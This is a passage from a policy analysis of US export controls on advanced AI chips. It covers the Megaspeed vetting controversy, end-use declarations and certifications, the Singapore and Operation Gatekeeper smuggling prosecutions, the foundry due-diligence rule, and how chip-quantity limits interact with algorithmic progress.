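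NVIDIA's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded, a spokesman told The New York Times, that it had no Chinese shareholders and was "wholly owned and operated" by a company with headquarters outside China. This seems to match the share register, but "operated" is harder to accept, given a director in Shanghai and the manager's account of absent colleagues. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies should have made NVIDIA question whether to supply it at all. NVIDIA officials said that Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

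Megaspeed's accounts also give reason to ask who financed its chips, which a shareholder check would not have done. According to AsiaOne, the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as supplier credit, leases or advance payments from customers, but each of these would mean that someone other than the shareholder was financing the chips. The New York Times could not establish where the money came from.

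US officials grew suspicious of Megaspeed because of the size of its purchases. In September 2024 a BIS official visited the company's data centre in Malaysia and found NVIDIA equipment still in boxes. Unopened boxes worry inspectors because a company can show them to a visitor and then ship them elsewhere, though they can also mean that a new site is behind schedule. Officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China, but as of October 2025 they had no conclusive evidence.

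Megaspeed denies any diversion. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that several inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers. This is Megaspeed's own account of what the inspectors concluded. The Commerce Department later handed its investigation to the Justice Department, and Singapore's police are also investigating the company over suspected breaches of local law.

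After a visit in October 2025, NVIDIA reported no evidence of diversion and described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud of a kind that US rules allow. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). If the count is right, it would rule out the smuggling of those chips, but it would not show who controls Megaspeed or whose work runs on them.

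Jensen Huang, who vouched for the count, was not neutral. In the same interview he described his dealings with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, as normal and related to Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews.com's *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that ten days later he acknowledged a personal relationship with her, and NVIDIA's board announced an independent investigation. Nobody has shown that the relationship affected the vetting. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed won NVIDIA's approval as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, and it is unclear whether the two Huangs had met by then. But employees who check a customer close to their own chief executive may hesitate to report bad news, and a supplier earns money when any customer passes. Officials therefore have reason to check a buyer of this size themselves before the chips leave, and the licence requirement of November 2026 for Singapore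 and Malaysia now gives them the chance.

In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director. One firm, Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of them as security for a $14 million loan. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, notes that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, and that Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The report adds to the suspicion around Huang but does not settle the case against Megaspeed, because the rack's presence at the site does not prove that Megaspeed supplied it. NVIDIA nonetheless told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments to Southeast Asia, according to GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業*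 (2026).

### When the owners change after approval

Megaspeed changed owners before it bought most of its chips, so a careful seller could have asked about 7Road before those sales. Selasih's sale to the Shenzhen group is harder to check for in advance, because it comes eighteen months after approval.

Selasih would probably have to report the sale. The EAR treat statements to BIS as continuing in effect, and anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing as soon as a material fact changes. If the licence file names the family as Selasih's owner, selling 60% to a Chinese group is clearly a material change, even though no chip has moved. The six-monthly reports under Data Center VEU need not cover ownership, but this general duty does. However, the duty relies on Selasih, which has the most to lose by reporting. The exporter has the same duty for its own statements, but a server maker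 that delivered its last batch a year ago has little reason to keep checking a Malaysian share register. BIS could make reporting more likely with a licence condition that requires notice before a sale closes, while Selasih still wants something from BIS.

BIS's response to new information about a customer depends on how many chips have yet to ship. It can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, which stops any shipment that has not left. The End-User Review Committee can also withdraw a validated end user's status.

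On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending validated status for three companies with chip plants in China: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). For these plants the status had covered American chipmaking equipment. BIS objected that the programme gave a few foreign companies a privilege that American chipmakers lacked. It did not accuse the three companies of diverting anything. The change took effect on 31 December, 120 days after publication. BIS said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences for 2026.

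The Dalian plant had changed owners while it held the status. Intel agreed in 2020 to sell its flash-memory business to the South Korean company SK Hynix for $9 billion. The plant passed to SK Hynix at the end of 2021, and the last part of the deal closed in March 2025. The entry that BIS removed that autumn still carried the Intel name. The sale was public, American officials knew of it, and SK Hynix already held validated status for another plant in China, so there is no sign that BIS was deceived. But an exporter that relied on the published list would have misidentified the plant's ultimate parent for more than three years. Checking the list would not have warned the exporter even if the buyer had come from a country that worried American officials.

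Withdrawal gave BIS power over the chip plants because they depend on a steady flow of parts, materials and service. A data centre is much less exposed, because once Selasih has installed its 1,000 H200s, it can run them for years without another delivery. BIS can refuse Selasih new chips, and can add it to the Entity List, which would also cut off US-origin spare parts. If the chips arrived or moved in breach of the rules, the EAR prohibit anyone who knows of the breach from servicing, financing or buying them. But a share sale that Selasih reports promptly may not breach any rule.

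US officials cannot seize a server in Johor, so getting the chips back would require the country where they are to act. Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud under its own laws, so its police can act on a false statement to a supplier but not on a breach of US rules alone. Malaysia has required permits for exports and transfers of NVIDIA chips since July 2025. Its officials therefore have a reason to intervene if the Shenzhen group tries to truck Selasih's servers to the port, but no obvious reason if the group leaves the machines where they are and appoints a new board.

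## Taking and testing the end-use declaration

Suppose the exporter is satisfied that a Malaysian family owns Selasih Compute. The exporter and BIS still don't know what Selasih will do with 1,000 H200s, so both have to start from what Selasih tells them.

Information about end use passes through several parties before it reaches BIS. Selasih's commercial clients tell Selasih who they are and what they want to compute. Selasih, as the ultimate consignee, tells the exporter what it will run itself and what it will rent out. The exporter puts this into a licence application, adds its own certifications and sends everything to BIS. An official who reads about one of Selasih's clients may therefore be reading the client's own description of itself, relayed by Selasih and then by the exporter.

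The EAR have a standard form for the consignee's declaration, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The consignee uses it to describe its business and state whether it will use the goods itself, build them into something else, resell them or send them abroad. It also promises to tell the exporter if the facts or its intentions change. This promise is useful when an honest customer changes its plans, but it does little about a customer that meant to run missile simulations from the start.

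### The certifications of January 2026

The longest published list of declarations for AI chips is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China and Macau, so it would not apply to Selasih's order. An exporter selling to a cloud company in Chengdu would have to address all nine items on the list. The table groups them by who has the facts.

| What the exporter certifies or submits | Who has the facts | What the exporter can check |
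|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications and its US sales to date | The chip's maker | Nearly everything, if the exporter is the maker |
| Enough supply for US customers, and sales to China within a set share of US sales | The maker and its foundries | Past sales; the part about future foundry capacity is a forecast |
| No military or weapons use, and no restricted party as buyer or remote user | The consignee and its clients | Names against the US lists, but not the use |
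| The consignee's procedures for screening its own customers | The consignee | That written procedures exist, but hardly whether staff follow them |
| A list of intended remote users with ties to eight places, including China and Russia | The consignee | The names on the list, but not the names left off it |
| Limits on what cloud clients may do with models trained on the chips | The consignee and its clients | Almost nothing after delivery |
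| The physical security of the site | The consignee | A good deal, by visiting |
| A laboratory test of every shipment | An independent laboratory | The laboratory's certificate |

The chip itself is the best-verified item. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. No independent examiner checks the declaration of use, although a buyer has far more reason to lie about its clients than NVIDIA has to lie about memory bandwidth. BIS does say that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks fit.

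BIS's summary of the rule is also stronger than the binding text. In the summary, the exporter certifies that the consignee will use rigorous procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips over the network, but the binding text only requires the exporter to submit a description of the procedures. An exporter could honestly describe weak procedures, and it would be up to the official reading the file to object.

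The provisions on cloud services rely on the consignee even more. If the Chengdu company rents out its machines, the exporter must verify that neither the company nor its clients will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. The exporter must also verify that no restricted party will get remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. But it may do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice means asking the company whose future conduct is in question. The weights are a file, and the exporter cannot see who copies it two years later.

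The list of remote users covers only clients that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a "Singapore-washed" client could stay off it. The list also includes only the users the consignee already intends to have when the exporter applies.

An exporter can file the application without the certification if it commits to sending it before the chips ship, so officials may start a case-by-case review before they have it. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such routine estimates are seldom realistic, but 17 minutes is too short to question a cloud company about its tenants.

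### Asking for the arithmetic

An exporter or official can test part of a declaration without leaving the office by checking whether the stated use needs the chips ordered. Selasih says half its order, 500 H200s, is for medical imaging. At half their theoretical speed, 500 H200s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ dense 8-bit operations in thirty days. If analysing one scan takes 10¹⁵ operations, Selasih could analyse 1.3 billion scans a month, or nearly forty for every person in Malaysia.

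Selasih could reply that it is training new models, which takes far more computing than running finished ones. That would be a reasonable answer, and it leads to further questions about who the engineers are, which hospitals supply the scans, and under what agreement. A company without a real imaging business has to forge the documents that a genuine company would already have, and keep them consistent with each other. These questions will expose a careless lie, but they may not expose a company that has a small imaging business and has exaggerated its needs.

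### Knowledge and red flags

The EAR do not require an exporter to do this for every customer. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that sees no warning signs, or "red flags", can generally rely on what the customer tells it unless a specific rule requires more. BIS's examples of red flags include a customer with little or no business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's line of work, a buyer that declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. BIS added eight more in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

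Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to investigate and ask about the use, the user or the destination. If the answers do not resolve the red flag, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expects the exporter to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

Many of the EAR's end-use rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, which officials can infer from the exporter's conscious disregard of facts it had or its wilful avoidance of facts. Three exporters that might have sold to Selasih illustrate how this works.

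The first exporter asks to see the imaging product, and Selasih shows it a polished demonstration and forged hospital contracts. Selasih has broken the rules by lying. The exporter had no knowledge of the missile work, so the end-use controls that depend on knowledge do not apply to it.

The second exporter notices that Selasih has three employees and no product. A sales manager writes to a colleague that it would be better not to ask. This is wilful avoidance, and the exporter is in much the same legal position as if Selasih had told it the truth.

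The third exporter processes the order without really reading the file. This is the hard case, because carelessness alone does not count as knowledge. Investigators would have to show that the warning signs were obvious enough for somebody at the company to have been aware of them.

Some duties, such as the new licence requirement for Malaysia, apply whatever the exporter knew. If the third exporter shipped without a licence because it wrongly believed that Selasih had an American parent and was exempt, it still violated the requirement. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving knowledge, although it considers the exporter's state of mind and compliance efforts when setting the amount. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

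The November rule's control on remote access depends on knowledge, which Morrison Foerster reads as knowledge at the time of the transaction. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also tells chip exporters, data centres and foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other D:5 countries. This makes it much harder for the third exporter to excuse itself by saying that it never checked.

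### When a false declaration pays

A simple model shows why the identity of the declarant matters as much as the questions. Let G be what the declarant gains if nobody detects the lie, L the loss it can be made to bear if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. Assume that a detected liar loses L and gets none of the gain. The expected return from lying is then:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive, so lying pays on average, when:

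p < G / (G + L)

If G and L are both $10 million, lying pays when the chance of detection is below 50%. If the declarant is a shell company with only $1 million to lose, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, so officials would have to catch more than nine in ten false declarations to make lying unprofitable.

Heavier penalties do not help much against a company like that. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the transaction and a fixed sum, originally $300,000, that rises with inflation. On a $40 million order, the penalty could reach $80 million. A declarant that could pay it would find lying worthwhile only if the chance of detection were below 11%. For the shell company, the threshold is still 91%, because it could not pay the larger penalty. To deter it, BIS would have to make the loss fall on someone with assets,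 for instance by requiring a guarantee from the ultimate parent or a deposit before delivery.

The model overstates deterrence because it assumes that a liar who is caught forfeits the gain. By then the chips may have gone and the owners may have taken the profit out of the company. If the declarant keeps G either way, lying pays whenever p is less than G/L. When G and L are both $10 million, lying pays unless detection is certain. The shell company comes out $9 million ahead even if officials always catch it.

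It also leaves out prison, which a director cannot avoid by keeping few assets in the company. The same Act allows up to twenty years in prison for a wilful violation, and that may deter people who would treat a fine as a cost of business. Customers that hope to buy chips for many years stand to lose all their later orders, so L is much larger for them than for a company set up for one purchase. A buyer working for a foreign military may not be considering money.

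Officials who detect a lie also have to prove it and reach the liar, who may be in a country that will not cooperate. A declarant can lower p by showing inspectors substitute hardware. Nobody has a good estimate of p, even inside these schemes. The model is useful for comparing declarants, but nobody should use it to calculate a penalty.

### The Singapore prosecutions

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud in acquiring servers that may have contained advanced NVIDIA chips. The following month, prosecutors told the court that the case involved about US$390 million. The defendants allegedly deceived the suppliers about who would use the servers. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) identifies the suppliers as Dell, Super Micro and Asus. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that, according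 to preliminary investigations, Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

In March 2025, K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's law and home affairs minister, said an anonymous tip had led the police to investigate what is now the best-documented prosecution over a false end-use declaration for AI servers. Nothing in the public account suggests that a supplier's own checks prompted the investigation.

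Prosecutors charged a fourth person in the case in April 2026. On 1 July they charged four companies and added counts of fraud and money laundering against some of the individuals. Chua reports that the authorities had by then seized S$56 million in assets. On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person with 41 counts, which CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes as consenting to money laundering by two companies in which he was a key officer.

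The 41 counts match 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports police allegations that the two companies obtained 917 servers from a third Singapore company between May 2024 and February 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) calls the servers "tainted" because prosecutors treat them as the proceeds of an earlier fraud. If each server held eight chips, as H200 servers usually do, the total was 7,336 chips, more than seven times Selasih's order.

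The police count is now five people and six companies. The first four defendants had entered no pleas by July 2026, so these are still allegations. If they are true, the server makers were in the position of the first exporter that sold to Selasih, or possibly the third. A court trying the buyers for fraud may not have to decide which. The money-laundering charges also cover companies that bought the servers later and may never have made a declaration to an American supplier, so in the model's terms, L extends beyond the company that lied.

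### Operation Gatekeeper

In the American case, the deception began with the exporter. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them.

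Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing firm. They alleged that buyers had obtained chips by claiming to buy for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, and that workers in American warehouses had put a false brand name on the goods. When the department announced the case, Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026, and the charges against the other two men were unproven.

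The department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted investigators, but it described more than $50 million in wire transfers from China that helped pay for the scheme. The authorities also seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash. A buyer can easily write "Thailand" on a form, but somebody has to pay for the chips, and a bank keeps a record of where the money came from. An exporter can therefore test the declaration by asking how a small, new customer is financing a large order, since that evidence is harder to invent.

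The two cases call for different safeguards. Questions about the end use might have helped Dell or Super Micro if their buyers were lying to them. They would not have helped with Hao Global, because the company making the declarations to the government was itself part of the scheme. The January 2026 certifications also depend on the exporter trying to tell the truth.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

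The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has faced the same problem further up the supply chain, with foundries that make chips designed by other companies, and it took a stricter approach there. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, and foundries used to rely heavily on the designer's account of it. In its foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, BIS concluded that designers trying to evade the controls could misstate a chip's performance in ways that a foundry would struggle to detect.

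Under an existing red flag, foundries were already supposed to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed. But a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the limits. A customer could also order pieces that were each below the threshold and have another company combine them in one package. The foundry could not always check by examining the design, because its contract might forbid it to open the file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

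The 2025 rule therefore reverses the starting point. It applies to logic chips made with processes of 16/14 nanometres or finer, which include most advanced processors. The foundry must presume that such a chip is an advanced data-centre chip under 3A090 and needs a licence for any destination, unless one of three kinds of evidence rebuts the presumption:

- **The designer's status.** BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised" because it meets published criteria.
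- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
- **An approved packager's check.** A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and confirms the count.

An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and must have no parent company from China or another D:5 country. It must also give information about its chips to the foundry, which reports it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that the status was meant to be temporary, because after a deadline a designer would keep it for only 180 days after applying for full approval. BIS (2026) moved that deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

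CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the foundry rule as a companion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which came out the same week. But when BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept and tightened the foundry rule.

Under the change, certain designers can no longer use the two kinds of evidence based on transistor counts. 이 (2026), in the Korean trade-press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that it affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or another listed country of concern, or in one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, for which BIS added licence requirements in the same rule. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from having AI chips made in Korea or Taiwan in pieces that each fall below the limit.

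An independent chip designer in Penang can therefore no longer rely on a foundry's count, however small its chip. It cannot get authorised status either, because none of the five newly added countries is in either of the two qualifying groups. BIS must approve it as a designer, or its foundry must get a licence. In 2025 BIS had replaced the designer's word with a measurement. It has now decided that the measurement is not enough for these designers and has gone back to vetting the companies, whose ownership is difficult to trace.

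A similar presumption for end use would be harder to apply, because a finished chip's transistors can be counted before it ships, but no laboratory can certify at that point that Selasih will use 500 H200s to analyse X-rays. The nearest equivalent is the new licence requirement for the five countries. It makes the exporter apply before shipping, but officials must still judge the buyer's account of how it will use the chips.

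### What the companies object to

The companies' practical complaint is that BIS asks them to vouch for things they cannot see. BIS partly agreed, since it cited the foundries' confidentiality contracts as a reason for the 2025 rule. It responded by choosing facts that the companies can establish. The foundry knows which process it used and can get the transistor count from the packager. BIS also points out that companies had asked for more detailed guidance on how to check a chip. These are good answers for foundries, but they do not help an exporter that has to vouch for how a cloud company will treat model weights.

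The burden of compliance is a separate objection, and smaller firms have the stronger case. 이 reports that mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status used the routes based on transistor counts. Six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's approved list are Korean, including Samsung Electronics, and 이 is concerned that the change will hurt Korean foundries and packagers. An honest designer in Singapore now faces an application and a wait that a competitor in Taiwan can avoid, at least until the competitor's own deadline.

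BIS responded in 2025 that the exceptions would spare the many low-risk transactions that a worldwide presumption would otherwise cover. That argument is weaker now that BIS has withdrawn two of the three exceptions from a group of countries. BIS now argues that the government needs to oversee companies there that want advanced chips made elsewhere. Whether this justifies the burden depends on how quickly BIS approves honest designers. Postponing the deadline by more than eight months at least gave them longer to apply.

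A member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce a Biden-era control so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Companies can submit comments on the November rule to BIS until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advise data centres, chip designers, foundries and packagers to consider commenting, and to review their customer checks and contracts now because the rule is already in force.

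## Setting limits on the chips a customer may hold

An official who cannot tell whether Selasih Compute's imaging business is real can still limit how many chips the company gets and how powerful each one is. These custody-based limits apply to the chips a customer holds, so an official can enforce them without knowing what the customer computes.

### Limits on each chip

Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its working memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and BIS says AMD's MI325X does too. BIS's summary also limits the rule to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule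 was published, but the binding text does not include that condition.

The bandwidth ceiling matters most for running language models. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H200 can read them 48 times a second and so produce about 48 tokens a second. A chip just under the ceiling could produce about 65. Operators recover much of the lost speed by serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them.

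BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, but memory that the chip reaches over an external link can count towards "interconnect bandwidth" instead. The exporter must report interconnect bandwidth, but this rule does not cap it, even though fast links let a buyer combine many chips on one job.

The independent laboratory tests each shipment to confirm that the chip's TPP, two bandwidths and packaged memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it picks another laboratory. Chips made abroad have to enter the United States for the test, which also exposes them to the 25% tariff.

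### The cap on shipments to China

A buyer can make up for slower chips by getting more of them, so the January rule also limits volume. The applicant must supply evidence that:

total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both totals are for the same model of chip. The US total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application.

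Suppose that American customers have received 800,000 H200s:

800,000 × 15,832 = 12,665,600,000 TPP

0.5 × 12,665,600,000 = 6,332,800,000 TPP

6,332,800,000 ÷ 15,832 = 400,000 chips

Every H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP), so TPP cancels out and the cap is one H200 for China for every two in the United States. If the United States has 800,000 and 250,000 have already gone to China, exporters can send 150,000 more.

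The cap never falls, because the US total includes every chip shipped since the model went on sale, even those their owners have scrapped. The cap stays at 400,000 even if American buyers move on to newer chips. Each model also has its own cap, so if American customers had bought 300,000 of another chip with a TPP of 20,000, exporters could send China 150,000 of those as well, adding 3 billion TPP.

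As worded, the cap covers all exports of a chip model, whoever ships them. A distributor would therefore need sales figures that only the chip's maker is likely to have. If two exporters each applied in the same week to ship the last 150,000 H200s allowed, both could truthfully say that their order fitted under the cap, so BIS would have to add the orders together to see that they exceeded it.

The cap also does not limit how many chips any one customer may receive. A single company in Chengdu could in principle receive all 400,000, limited only by the quantity on its licences. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio suits that purpose, but it does not identify how much computing would be dangerous for China to have, and it allows more chips as American sales grow.

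### The country allocations of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have set absolute limits. The countries between the closest US allies and the arms-embargoed states, Malaysia among them, would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H200s) in total for 2025 to 2027, according to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Applications within the allocation would have had a presumption of approval, and BIS would have denied those beyond it. A government that gave the United States certain assurances could have had its allocation doubled.

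The allocations excluded chips licensed before 2025 and chips for validated end users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Validated end users had separate limits. Those with universal status could place at most 25% of their AI computing power in the middle group of countries, 7% in any one of these, and, if they were American, 50% outside the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). An American cloud company with a million H200s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire allocation, without using up any of it.

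BIS said that it had published figures for three years to give industry predictability while reducing the risk from the largest clusters of chips.

### What a given number of chips can compute

A limit on chips does restrict computing, because a chip can perform only so many operations a second. Suppose that a customer holds 10,000 H200s. Each has a theoretical speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the customer's software achieves 40% of that, a share known as utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips perform:

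10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The customer can raise this figure somewhat with better software or by training with 8-bit numbers, which can double the number of operations. But the customer cannot far exceed the figure without more chips or more time. The table shows how long different holdings take, at the same utilisation, to reach two totals that often appear in AI regulation.

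| H200s held | Days to reach 10²⁵ operations | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Selasih's order) | 293 | 2,926 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 293 |
| 49,900 (one country's allocation in 2025) | 6 | 59 |

So a limit on how many chips a customer may hold mainly slows the customer down. Selasih would need eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and its chips would be long out of date by then. A customer with ten times as many chips could finish the same run in under ten months.

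### What the calculation leaves open

The formula does not take account of who uses the chips. The 10,000 chips perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days whether a hospital, a weapons laboratory or a tenant in Beijing logs in. The November 2026 rule on large rentals addresses part of this problem, but it limits the rental service, not possession of the chips.

The formula also treats each customer separately. If three companies hold 10,000 H200s each and run one job across all three sites, together they can perform 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. BIS anticipated one version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which counted purchases by ultimate parent, so that sister companies shared a single allowance. Counting by parent does not help when unrelated companies rent their machines to the same client. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled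 Guarantees* (2025) reports significant uncertainty about how well training works across several data centres, but considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models on large numbers of home computers.

A customer can also switch its chips between training models and running them without changing its chip count. Telling the two apart takes detailed records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, type, user and the model involved. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing in one case and 20% in the other. They argue that the basic version of their method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Neither BIS nor an exporter selling to Selasih has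 such records.

The distinction matters because a customer can do a lot without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways. Letting a finished model reason for longer or try many answers can change how dangerous it is without further training. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. One per cent of 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁴, which Selasih's 1,000 H200s could perform in 29 days. If Selasih obtained the weights of a model that would take it eight years to train, it could adapt the model to missile work in about a month.

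### Algorithmic progress and fixed limits

Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the same number of operations also produces a more capable model each year. In January 2025 BIS used 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for controlling model weights. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time.

Less than two years later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. A customer with 10,000 H200s could therefore match the operations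 used to train any one of these models in under ten months, and the smaller ones in much less time.

The customer might still be unable to produce the same models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and a cloud company in Chengdu would have to invent, buy or steal the methods. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" models, so it may leave out the strongest. Vladimir Nesov made this point in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that called the disclosure bad news for international agreements based on monitoring computing power. Nesov answered that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a developer still needs 10²⁶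 operations to match it.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing needed to reach a given capability is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold. It checks this figure by comparing the computing used to train earlier models with that used to train later models of matching capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold across several studies.

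To see what this does to a fixed limit, take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. Training it in 90 days takes about 32,500 H200s at 40% utilisation. If training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the number needed after t years is:

32,500 ÷ gᵗ

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | H200s needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
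| 6 | 5,400 | 900 | 150 |
| 60 | 540 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

Few people would expect a sixtyfold gain to continue for three years. But even at the lowest rate, a limit of 10,000 chips that rules out this training run today would no longer do so after about thirteen months. *The Closing Window* argues that if the trend continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing power would probably be infeasible.

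The usual answer is to revise the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly review training thresholds, and notes that the European Commission can already update the EU AI Act's threshold without full approval by Parliament. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that since June 2026 the company has proposed that regulators set the threshold for large AI developers at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure it had earlier supported as a starting point in California.

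Chip limits are harder to revise than training thresholds. A regulator can apply a lower threshold to the next training run, but once chips have been delivered, BIS can only refuse to license more. A quantity that looks cautious when BIS grants a four-year licence may therefore be generous by the end of it. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 H200s would be as useful for training after four years as 810,000 are today, provided the customer kept up with the best methods.

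### The case for counting chips

The argument for limiting the chips a customer may hold is that officials can enforce the limit. Ten thousand H200s fill about 1,250 servers and draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, so somebody has to ship them, house them and connect them to the grid. It is far easier for an inspector to count the servers than to find out what they are running. Advanced chips are also scarce, so a customer that BIS turns down cannot easily find as many elsewhere. Supply is tight enough that BIS makes exporters certify that sales to China will not take foundry capacity from American buyers.

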